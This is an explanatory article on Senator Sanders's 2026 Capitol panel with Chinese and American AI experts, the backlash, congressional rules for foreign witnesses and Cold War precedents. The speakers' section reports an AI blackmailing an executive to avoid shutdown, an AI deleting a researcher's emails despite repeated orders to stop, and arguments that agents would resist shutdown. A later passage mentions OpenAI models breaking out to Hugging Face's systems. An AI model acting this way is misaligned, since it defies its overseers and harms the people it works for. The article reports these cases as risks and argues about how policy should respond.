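# Chinese AI experts before US lawmakers: the dispute between engagement and China hawks

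## The April 2026 panel at the US Capitol and the reaction to it

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the US Capitol about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Two of his four speakers were AI governance experts from Beijing, who joined by video. The guest list caused a political row before the event. The Treasury Secretary accused Sanders of asking foreigners how America should regulate AI, and the chair of the House Intelligence Committee called him a threat to national security. Sanders replied that President Trump was himself about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping.

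The dispute over the Capitol panel is part of a wider argument in Washington about engaging with China on AI. Supporters of engagement want US policymakers to talk with Chinese officials and experts about AI risks even as the two countries compete. China hawks see China chiefly as an adversary and distrust cooperation with it, including on AI.

### The event and its terms

Sanders held the panel as his own event, not as a formal committee hearing with an official record, and nobody testified. He invited four people, chaired the conversation and asked the questions. He presented the evening as his own project in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, which his office published on his Senate website.

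The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It began at 7 p.m. on 29 April in Washington, which was 7 a.m. on 30 April in Beijing, which is why Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance gives the later date in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The audience in the room was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

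Max Tegmark, a physicist who does AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had organized a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The same year, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, had initiated a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The panelists from Beijing were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of the same committee. Zeng said during the panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a public statement against building superintelligence. Sanders had invited nobody who doubts the danger, so the agreement among his guests is weak evidence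 of how far AI researchers in general agree.

The evening's discussion centered on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks. Tegmark described a stronger system, one that beats humans "by huge margins at every job" and can also run robots. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The speakers had both outcomes in mind, though Tegmark's description of the bad case, that we "end civilization as we know it", is less specific. He also talked about "today's most powerful AI systems", which people in the industry call frontier models.

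### What the speakers said

Sanders opened by saying that four AI companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers in 2026, and that their owners were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Then he asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

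Tegmark and Krueger said no, and Zeng agreed that the danger is real. Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively to deal with AI. In the newsletter Pekingnology's transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Tegmark says that such warnings are if anything "sugarcoating it". He put the risk well above 20% if companies press ahead with no regulation. Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts, and said that Hinton's own estimate is closer to 50% but that Hinton lowers it out of respect for other experts. Krueger also said that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad, citing several surveys that he did not name. The three men's estimates are not directly comparable, because Hinton's is for extinction, Tegmark's is for the end of civilization without regulation, and Krueger's assumes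 that nobody acts. They are better read as a sign of how worried each man is.

Krueger then explained how people could lose control of AI. He worries less about chatbots than about AI agents, which companies design to act for long periods without human oversight. Because nobody checks each step, an agent has to have the right goals. Researchers call the work of giving it those goals alignment, and they do not know how to do it reliably. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not pursue that goal once it was off.

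Tegmark traced that last step to a prediction that the researcher Steve Omohundro made almost 20 years ago, and said that an experiment had since confirmed it. In the experiment, an AI learned that it would be switched off at 5 p.m. It found evidence in the company's email that the chief executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife and colleagues unless he cancelled it. Nobody had suggested blackmail to the AI. Krueger described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox. It started deleting all the emails and continued even as the researcher repeatedly told it to stop. Neither case was close to a catastrophe, since Tegmark's was an experiment and Krueger himself called his "very low-stakes". But in both, an AI did something that no one had asked for and that a person clearly did not want, and this part of the argument had previously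 been only theoretical.

According to Pekingnology's transcript, Tegmark and Krueger both think engineers are a long way from being able to look inside an AI system and check its goals. Tegmark said that programmers wrote the intelligence into the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, whereas developers now "grow" a system by feeding a simple architecture huge amounts of data and computing power, and do not fundamentally understand how its abilities arise. His group at MIT spent years on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. He has decided to leave the field because he thinks people are much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it. Krueger recalled that when he asked a workshop full of researchers whether anyone thought they had solved the problem, nobody raised a hand.

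Krueger guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took 20. He said AI companies already use AI to write almost all of their code and are trying to automate the research as well. He compared the result to "summoning an alien species". Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see whether the smartest species is in the cages. Krueger added that people have driven many species extinct without malice, by destroying their habitat while pursuing some other project. Much of the argument rests on these comparisons, which assume that a superintelligence would have projects of its own that compete with human needs. That assumption relies on Krueger's earlier point about alignment.

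Tegmark was the more specific of the two about what to do. He said that a health inspector who finds rats in a Washington sandwich shop can stop the owner from selling sandwiches, but has no power to stop the same owner from selling AI girlfriends to ten-year-olds or a superintelligence that nobody can control. He wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug and car makers must. He reasons that a company that needs approval will put its effort into products that can easily get it, such as an AI that helps to cure cancer.

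Sanders raised the usual objection that such rules would make the US lose the AI race to China. Tegmark replied with the story of Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and said that permitting such products because of China "makes absolutely no sense". NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* quotes his earlier remark on the NonZero podcast that American companies have found that the easiest way to avoid regulation is to say "But China!" Krueger told Sanders that when he calls for a slowdown, the two replies he hears most are "what about China?" and that nothing can be done. He calls the second belief the "myth of inevitability". In his view, nobody can know that China would refuse to stop, because the US government has never seriously proposed it to Beijing.

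Tegmark argued that China might agree even without trusting the United States. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and that the other knew it too. He thinks the same logic applies to superintelligence, because whoever builds it first loses control to it and neither government wants to be overthrown. Each therefore has a reason to hold back and to keep everyone else from building it. The argument depends on the premise that the winner loses control. A government that expects to keep control of its superintelligence has an incentive to build it first, and Tegmark conceded as much when he said that the incentives will align "once it becomes better known" in national security circles that the race is self-defeating.

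The Chinese speakers were milder in tone. Zeng said nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, but he disagreed with Krueger's bleak picture and thinks people might build a "super altruistic" AI. Xue called international efforts so far "fragmented", rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries, and proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese scientists would work on safety standards together. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance later described the evening as a "joint warning", which overstates it a little, because the four issued no joint statement and Zeng and Krueger disagreed in public.

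Near the end, Sanders said he was "surprised and delighted" that AI safety seemed to be on the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, and asked what stood in the way of cooperation. Krueger blamed a lack of interest and will. Tegmark saw both growing in the United States, in what he jokingly calls the "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition", named after Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Tegmark had been on Bannon's podcast that day.

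### The reaction

The criticism began two days before the event. On Monday 27 April, the date given in Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In a post quoted at length in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, he compared this to "channeling Hugo Chavez", the late socialist president of Venezuela, for economic advice. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

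Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted on the same Monday that Tsinghua has "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", Fox News reported. He contrasted the invitation with Beijing's recent decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore. He argued that China was locking up its best AI assets while Sanders wanted to "hand them a seat at the table". Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, was more measured in the same report. He called Sanders's concerns "overstated, but I respect them", and considered questions about child safety and lost jobs legitimate. But he said Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them.

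Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Andreessen has a stake in the outcome because his firm, according to NonZero, helps fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that backs a group called Build American AI. That group's director, Nathan Leamer, wrote that Sanders had let members of "CCP-controlled organizations zoom into his anti innovation party". NonZero likened such attacks to McCarthyism, the hunt for supposed communists in 1950s America, but acknowledged that Leamer had not tried to get anybody fired.

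Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, made the strongest accusation. In a Fox Business interview about the planned panel, summarized in Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*, he said that "Senator Sanders is a communist" and "he is a threat to national security". The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) published the quotes on 29 April. In that clip, Crawford cited a trip Sanders made to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and a supposed fondness for Chinese communism, but did not claim that the panel would leak anything.

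The Washington Post's editorial board joined the criticism afterwards with an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quoted the board as writing that Zeng and Xue "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails", which matches the transcript only loosely. Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and planned dialogues among the efforts he considered fragmented, and he proposed joint work by scientists. In the Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter, Butler's *Bernie the Dupe* presented Sanders as a useful idiot for China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that Sanders was taking lessons in ethics from one of the world's worst human rights abusers.

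Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that courts conservatives, regards Beijing as an adversary but did not object to talks, saying only that the US government must conduct them "from a position of strength". Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, which quotes him, also describes how far Sanders had departed from both parties, since most Democrats as well as Republicans talk about AI as a race with China. Sanders has also gone further than most on domestic policy. He introduced a bill in March to halt new data centers and in September proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) covered.

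Sanders had answered his critics on the afternoon of the panel, before it began. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". Competition with China was real, he added, but it "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" to make AI safe (both quoted in Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). On 11 May, days before the summit, he welcomed the news that the two governments planned to discuss AI risks (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

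The comparison with Trump is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Americans should not discuss AI with Chinese counterparts at all. Bessent's complaint was narrower. He objected to foreigners having a say in American rules, and a president who negotiates with Xi is not asking him for advice on domestic law. Then again, the plan for American regulation that evening came from Tegmark, while Xue and Zeng, when they talked about regulation, mostly described China's. (The halt to superintelligence that Zeng supports would, of course, bind American companies too.)

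Most of the critics argued about whom Xue and Zeng speak for and whether China would use conversations like this one to slow a rival down, and said little about whether AI is dangerous. People who believe that AI could escape any government's control are probably more willing to accept some risk on both points than people who think the main danger is losing the lead to Beijing.

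## How Congress can hear foreign experts: hearings, forums and briefings

In April, Sanders could not call a committee hearing on his own. A hearing is a formal session of a congressional committee, and the chair, who comes from the majority party, decides when to hold one. Republicans controlled the Senate, so Sanders was the ranking member, or most senior minority senator, on the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee (HELP). He still used that title in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Sanders, 2026). Like any member of Congress, he could find a room and invite people.

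Lawmakers have four main ways to hear an outside expert:

| Format | Who decides | Record | Standing of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | The chair, though the minority can call some witnesses | Official transcript and written statements | A witness, whom the chair can put under oath |
| Member-hosted forum | Any member | Whatever the host chooses to publish | A guest |
| Private briefing | The member or committee that calls it | Usually nothing public | An informal adviser |
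| Written submission | The committee, which judges whether the text is relevant | The text, printed with the hearing | An author whom nobody questions |

The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes how House hearings work. The chair must normally announce a hearing at least a week ahead, and the public can attend unless the committee votes to close it. Each member may question each witness for five minutes. The minority party can demand at least one day with witnesses it chooses. Senate committees have their own rules, but members of both parties ask questions there too. At the Capitol panel, Sanders asked all the questions, so Xue and Zeng never had to answer a hostile one. A hearing would have given them more official standing but also subjected them to tougher questioning.

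Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, as first reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* quoted Sanders's letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that Congress "needs serious discussions about this issue". The briefing had taken place by 19 September, when Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that Tegmark saw it as a sign of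 growing concern in Washington.

A closed session lets senators ask basic questions without worrying how they look, but outsiders cannot check what the experts told them. That would probably make critics more suspicious if the experts came from Beijing. None of the three announced speakers did, but Hinton is British and Canadian. Bessent's complaint about "foreign nationals", taken literally, would cover him too, although the objection to the Capitol panel was really about China.

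Journalists and even organizers often confuse these formats. Common Dreams, for example, called the September briefing a "hearing". The difference matters because a hearing carries the authority of Congress, and most of the rules on disclosure and remote testimony apply only to hearings.

### The rules for a witness who lives in China

Congress recognizes no rule against testimony by foreigners, including foreign officials. But committees have no authority over foreign governments, so when they want information from one, they traditionally turn the hearing into a briefing and do not require an oath. A House subcommittee did this in 2007 to hear a French diplomat and a former member of the Russian parliament on nuclear proliferation.

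A committee could not force Xue or Zeng to appear. The standing rules of Congress do not authorize subpoenas abroad. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Service of documents at request of Congressional committees*, Foreign Service officers have "no authority" to serve legal process for congressional investigations and must refer requests to the State Department. American courts can summon people from overseas, but only US nationals and residents, under the statute described in the Department of Justice's *Subpoenas*. In 1985 a Senate committee tried and failed to subpoena a Soviet sailor whose ship was docked in American waters. Persuasion has worked better, as in 2010, when House investigators got a group of Afghans with alleged Taliban ties, whom they were investigating, to meet them at a hotel in Dubai.

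A Chinese expert who agreed to testify in the House would have to file a disclosure under the truth-in-testimony rule, which applies to anyone testifying in a nongovernmental capacity. Witnesses must list any contracts, grants or payments from a foreign government in the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing, with the amount and country. The rule also covers money paid to an organization the witness represents, according to the House disclosure form. Witnesses must also name any organization with an interest in the subject that they serve as a director, officer or adviser. The committee publishes the disclosure no later than a day after the testimony.

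Tsinghua is a state university, so Xue would probably have had a lot to declare, but nobody had to ask him because Sanders held a forum. Everyone at the Capitol panel already knew that he works for a Chinese public institution. The form might have shown how much money the Chinese government had put into his work on AI, which is more useful for judging his independence.

The disclosure rule is fairly weak, however. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that witnesses largely decide which payments relate to the subject, and each committee polices its own hearings. A resolution introduced in 2021, which Legilist summarizes, would have barred witnesses who knowingly gave false answers, but the House never adopted it. Witnesses must also state on the form whether they are registered foreign agents. Responsible Statecraft describes the indictment of Sue Mi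 Terry, a Korea specialist who answered no at three House hearings between 2016 and 2022. Prosecutors alleged that she was working for a foreign government and had kept Congress from "fairly evaluating" her testimony. Terry looked independent, and that kind of deception is less likely from a professor introduced as the chair of a Chinese national committee.

Xue and Zeng spoke by video in April, but they would have had difficulty testifying that way in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) says that witnesses must normally appear in person. A nongovernmental witness can testify remotely only if the chair finds the testimony "necessary", "extreme hardship or other exceptional circumstances" prevent the witness from coming, and the majority leader, who was a Republican in April 2026, approves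 in writing. The regulations bar remote testimony from people "testifying in a government capacity". This ban is evidently meant for American officials, but a committee that saw Xue as a representative of Beijing might apply it to him too.

The alternative is to fly to Washington, which requires a visa. The State Department issues visas, so the executive branch could in practice block a witness a committee wanted to hear.

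The Foreign Agents Registration Act, one of two other laws that often come up in arguments of this kind, requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Being Chinese or working at a Chinese university is not enough to trigger it. The law is harder to apply to a scholar who speaks to Congress at the Chinese government's request, and it is unclear whether someone speaking by video from Beijing is acting "in the United States".

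The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for US citizens to deal with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. It could not apply to Xue or Zeng, who are not US citizens, and it is unclear whether it applies to members of Congress such as Sanders. In the 1970s, after two senators had contact with the Cuban government, the State Department concluded that the act did not appear to stop members from talking to foreign officials as part of their legislative duties. The Constitution also protects what members say in the course of legislating. Critics accused 47 Republican senators of violating the act in 2015, after they wrote to Iran's leaders to warn that a nuclear deal with President Obama might not last. The case against a public conversation with two professors about AI safety is much weaker, because the senators' letter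 was addressed to a foreign government and seemed meant to undermine American policy.

The remaining complaint is political, that such invitations interfere with the president's diplomacy. In the best-known recent example, also from 2015, House Speaker John Boehner did not consult the White House before inviting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a fierce critic of the Iran talks, to address Congress. Sanders's panel hardly fits this pattern, because Trump himself was about to discuss AI with Xi.

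### Soviet scientists at a Senate forum in 1983

Congress heard from Soviet experts during the Cold War, at times when many Americans considered the Soviet Union a mortal threat. The closest precedent for the Capitol panel is a forum on nuclear winter that Democratic Senator Edward Kennedy and Republican Senator Mark Hatfield held on 8 December 1983. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the planet, perhaps enough to kill people in countries that were not bombed.

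The main contemporary account is the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984). The federation, an arms control group, hosted the Soviet visitors and was hardly neutral. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation. He brought the physician A. S. Pavlov, the climate modeler Vladimir Alexandrov and the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, who presented a popular science program on Soviet television. The Americans included the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

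Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, delivered Kennedy's invitation to Velikhov, as von Hippel, the federation's chairman at the time, later recalled. According to a separate account by the federation, Velikhov at first said no when they spoke in the Soviet Union, with less than three weeks to go. He wondered instead about testifying from Moscow over a television link. The idea was plausible, since he and three colleagues had addressed a scientific conference by satellite a few weeks earlier, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*.

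Alexandrov's side came to the forum with a real scientific result. He and a colleague had used a three-dimensional climate model to calculate how far temperatures would fall, and their answer was similar to the one Sagan's group got from a simpler, one-dimensional model. Soviet spokesmen presented this as independent confirmation, and many people in the West at first accepted it. But the Soviet team had taken its assumptions about how much sunlight the smoke and dust would block, and for how long, from a 1982 article by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, which had also inspired the American calculations. The agreement suggested that the predicted cooling was not a quirk of one climate model, but it was much weaker evidence that a war would produce that much smoke.

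The conversation soon moved from climate to policy. Velikhov endorsed a freeze on nuclear arsenals as a "first step", and Kapitsa said that "the choice is one freeze or another". The freeze was Kennedy and Hatfield's own cause, and Moscow supported it too. Like Sanders, Kennedy had picked guests likely to agree with him. He ended by calling the world's arsenals "a doomsday machine" that people now had to dismantle.

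The same issue of the federation's journal shows that Kennedy could hear only from scientists whom the Soviet government allowed to travel. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, was not among them. He was in internal exile in Gorky, and two days after the forum a senior Soviet legislator defended his treatment by calling him mentally sick.

Von Hippel liked the visitors and thought it wrong to dismiss them as propagandists, but he pointed out another problem. The American press published a lot about American weapons and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable, so when the two sides discussed technical details, they talked mostly about US systems. He feared that this lent "tacit support" to the Soviet claim that Moscow only responded to American moves. AI talks could have a similar problem if one side's laboratories disclose much more than the other's.

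Reagan administration officials were wary of joint work with Soviet scientists. In a 1985 debate, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Carl Sagan proposed that a US-Soviet team study nuclear winter. Richard Perle of the Defense Department rejected the idea, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Perle also thought an effective deterrent was the best protection against nuclear winter, so he had little reason to want the research.

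The forum helped build relationships, but it changed no law or treaty. Velikhov's delegation spent several more days in Washington, Princeton and Boston discussing arms control and science, and he was already organizing joint studies with American groups on subjects such as weapons in space and how to carry out a freeze. Roald Sagdeev, who succeeded him as head of the Soviet scientists' committee on the nuclear threat, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Velikhov was a "very important alternative channel" between the superpowers when serious official discussions had stopped. Sagdeev was part of that channel himself, so he may overrate it. It is harder to establish whether nuclear winter worried Soviet leaders. According to a declassified American assessment from December 1984, posted in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, their private views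 were "not known".

### A Soviet marshal before a House committee in 1989

On 21 July 1989 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev testified before the full House Armed Services Committee. He had been chief of the Soviet general staff until the previous year and was Mikhail Gorbachev's chief military adviser. The chairman, Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat, told him that no Soviet official so senior had ever appeared before a congressional committee. The Los Angeles Times published the Associated Press report as *House Hears Soviet Arms Concerns* (1989).

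Akhromeyev asked for talks on naval forces and called the American refusal a serious obstacle to arms control in every other area. The Soviet Union suspected that Washington wanted deep cuts to armies in Europe, where Moscow was strong, and would then build up the US Navy without limit. Akhromeyev also gave what looked like a detailed account of Soviet troops, weapons and spending, and put the military budget at 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4% of gross national product. The committee could not verify these official figures on the spot, but it could now compare them with American intelligence.

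Some conservative committee members and other lawmakers said it was inappropriate to give the Soviets "such a sounding board". Aspin had heard this objection earlier in the year, when he invited lower-ranking Soviet officials. He replied that these witnesses gave a unique insight into official Soviet thinking. When he announced the hearing, he called it a chance to question a top Soviet officer "on our turf by our rules", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Soviet Army Official to Testify*.

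The hearing was also consistent with the administration's own diplomacy. Akhromeyev was in Washington as the guest of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A week after the hearing, President George H. W. Bush met with him in the Oval Office for about an hour and discussed the arms negotiations (Cooper, 1989, *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Cooper on the President's Meeting*). Aspin's committee traveled to the Soviet Union in August.

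Akhromeyev did not get the naval limits he wanted. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe included none. This case is a fairly good counterexample to the fear that a legislature that listens to an adversary will end up adopting its position. It is only one case, though, and the US Navy strongly opposed what Akhromeyev was asking for. A foreign guest whose message suits a powerful domestic group might have more influence.

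### Where the comparison with China fails

Congress has heard from a rival's experts before, as the Soviet precedents show, but those precedents are less helpful for judging whether doing so on AI is wise.

Aspin's defense worked because everybody in the room knew that Akhromeyev spoke for his government. Sanders, by contrast, presented Xue and Zeng as scientists with a shared concern, an approach that works best if they speak for themselves. If they turn out to speak more for their government, Sanders could still use Aspin's argument, but he would have to introduce them differently.

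Akhromeyev also knew the forces under discussion and had recently commanded them. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems in both China and the United States, and neither Xue nor Zeng runs such a company. They can describe Chinese policy debates and safety research, but cannot give inside figures on those systems comparable to a troop count.

In 1983, Soviet and American scientists could both run climate models of a smoke-filled atmosphere and compare the resulting temperatures. The agreement between Alexandrov and Sagan about the climate was still weaker evidence than it looked. Agreement between Chinese and American researchers about AI is weaker evidence again, because nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would behave. The risk estimates that Sanders's guests gave in April were personal judgments.

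Finally, the Soviet Union was a military rival that sold little advanced technology abroad, so Kennedy's guests could be accused of serving Soviet military interests but hardly commercial ones. China competes with the United States for AI customers and over technical standards as well as for military advantage. A Chinese expert who recommends tighter rules for American laboratories could therefore be right about the danger and still be helping Chinese companies.

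### Who will send the invitations from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By 6 November, the Associated Press projected that they would hold at least 54 seats in the Senate, counting allies such as Sanders, and 253 in the House (Robinson, 2026, *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair*). Senate Democrats have since chosen Chuck Schumer as majority leader over a challenger from the party's left (CBS News, 2026, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). He announced the rest of the leadership on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, 2026, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*).

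Sanders told Robinson that he intends to chair HELP again, as he did two years ago. He could then call hearings and invite Xue or Zeng as witnesses. Because the committee is responsible for labor and education, it could naturally take up AI through jobs and children's use of chatbots. But his first priority for the committee is Medicare for All, his plan for universal public health insurance, as Campbell (2026) also reported in *Sanders*.

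Rick Crawford, who called Sanders a threat to national security, will lose the chair of the House Intelligence Committee when Republicans lose their majority. The new House must also decide whether to keep its select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but cannot write laws. The House created that committee only for the current Congress, with a final report due by 31 December 2026. The restrictions on remote witnesses expire at the same time. If the House renews them unchanged, a Democratic majority leader will decide whether someone in Beijing may testify by video.

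A Democratic majority may not want to hear from Chinese experts, since most Democrats also talk about AI as a race with China. If a House committee does invite one, Republicans can use the minority's right to call witnesses to have a China hawk testify as well.

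## What engagement and hawkishness mean, and who holds each view

The argument over the Capitol panel mixes three separate proposals: that American policymakers talk with Chinese experts about the dangers of AI, that the US government make an agreement with China to limit those dangers, and that the United States slow its own AI development. Sanders supports all three, so his critics tend to attack them together, but many people in Washington accept one and reject another.

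Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, accepts only talks, and wants them to be with Chinese officials. On 13 May, in the week of Trump's trip to China, he wrote to Bessent and four other senior officials that it was "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI there. In the letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he called it naive to seek an AI "grand bargain" or anything like arms control. He thinks Beijing has a long record of breaking its commitments and an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one. He also wants the United States to "maintain and extend its lead".

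Banks proposed a test for what to discuss. If the United States would want to adopt a policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, it should ask China to do the same. The two governments could then discuss how to keep AI models away from terrorists, for example. The test is prudent, but it rules out most arms control agreements, since countries usually sign them to get restraint that neither side would want to exercise alone. Whether a halt to superintelligence passes the test depends on what one believes about AI. If Tegmark is right that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, the United States should hold back regardless of what China does. Banks and Tegmark could therefore agree about China's trustworthiness and still disagree about a halt.

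In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a position close to Banks's, but from a friendlier starting point. They want the two governments to exchange technical best practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiating a deal, and to keep export controls out of the discussion.

It is also possible to want limits on AI at home and less contact with China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut American AI research off from China, which would ban far more than panels. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee have also proposed restricting the use of AI in fields such as medicine and banking, according to Responsible Statecraft. (Limiting what people may use AI for is milder than slowing its development, so Hawley is only a partial example.)

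### Sanders's own program

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, a month before the panel. The U.S. Senate draft would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and then expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require the government to review AI products before their release and ensure that workers share in the profits. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising household electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs and win the approval of nearby communities.

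The conditions for ending the moratorium combine AI safety with much of Sanders's economic program. Even if Congress addressed the risks of superintelligence, the moratorium could not end until Congress also settled construction wages.

The draft also includes an export ban, which was largely overlooked in the dispute over the panel. The Commerce Department would have to stop sales of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. China almost certainly has no such laws, so the ban would probably cut it off from American AI hardware. On this point Sanders is stricter than the Trump administration, which granted licenses in May for sales of older Nvidia chips to China. The ban would also apply to most American allies. A hawk could still object that if the United States stopped building data centers, it would lose much of the benefit of denying chips to China.

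Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. Her office lists them in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

In a statement of 11 May on the Trump-Xi talks, Sanders asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and work out "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior, to ensure that AI models are safe, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his office. Within two weeks, he had gone from hosting a conversation among experts to calling for a treaty.

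In September, Sanders returned to domestic law with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies backed the bill and that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress.

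The ban is broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might cover models already on sale. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

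Sanders and Casar would start the pause in the United States without waiting for China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause with no international agreement. Two heads of AI companies whom Sanders likes to cite, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, hold roughly that position. Sanders quoted both in support of slowing down when he announced the data center bill, but *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, shows that both had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too.

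Sanders told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, and pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is a decent argument for an agreement between rivals but a poor one for the United States pausing first, because Reagan negotiated during a large American arms buildup, which many conservatives credit for the treaty.

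### Democrats who want talks but not a moratorium

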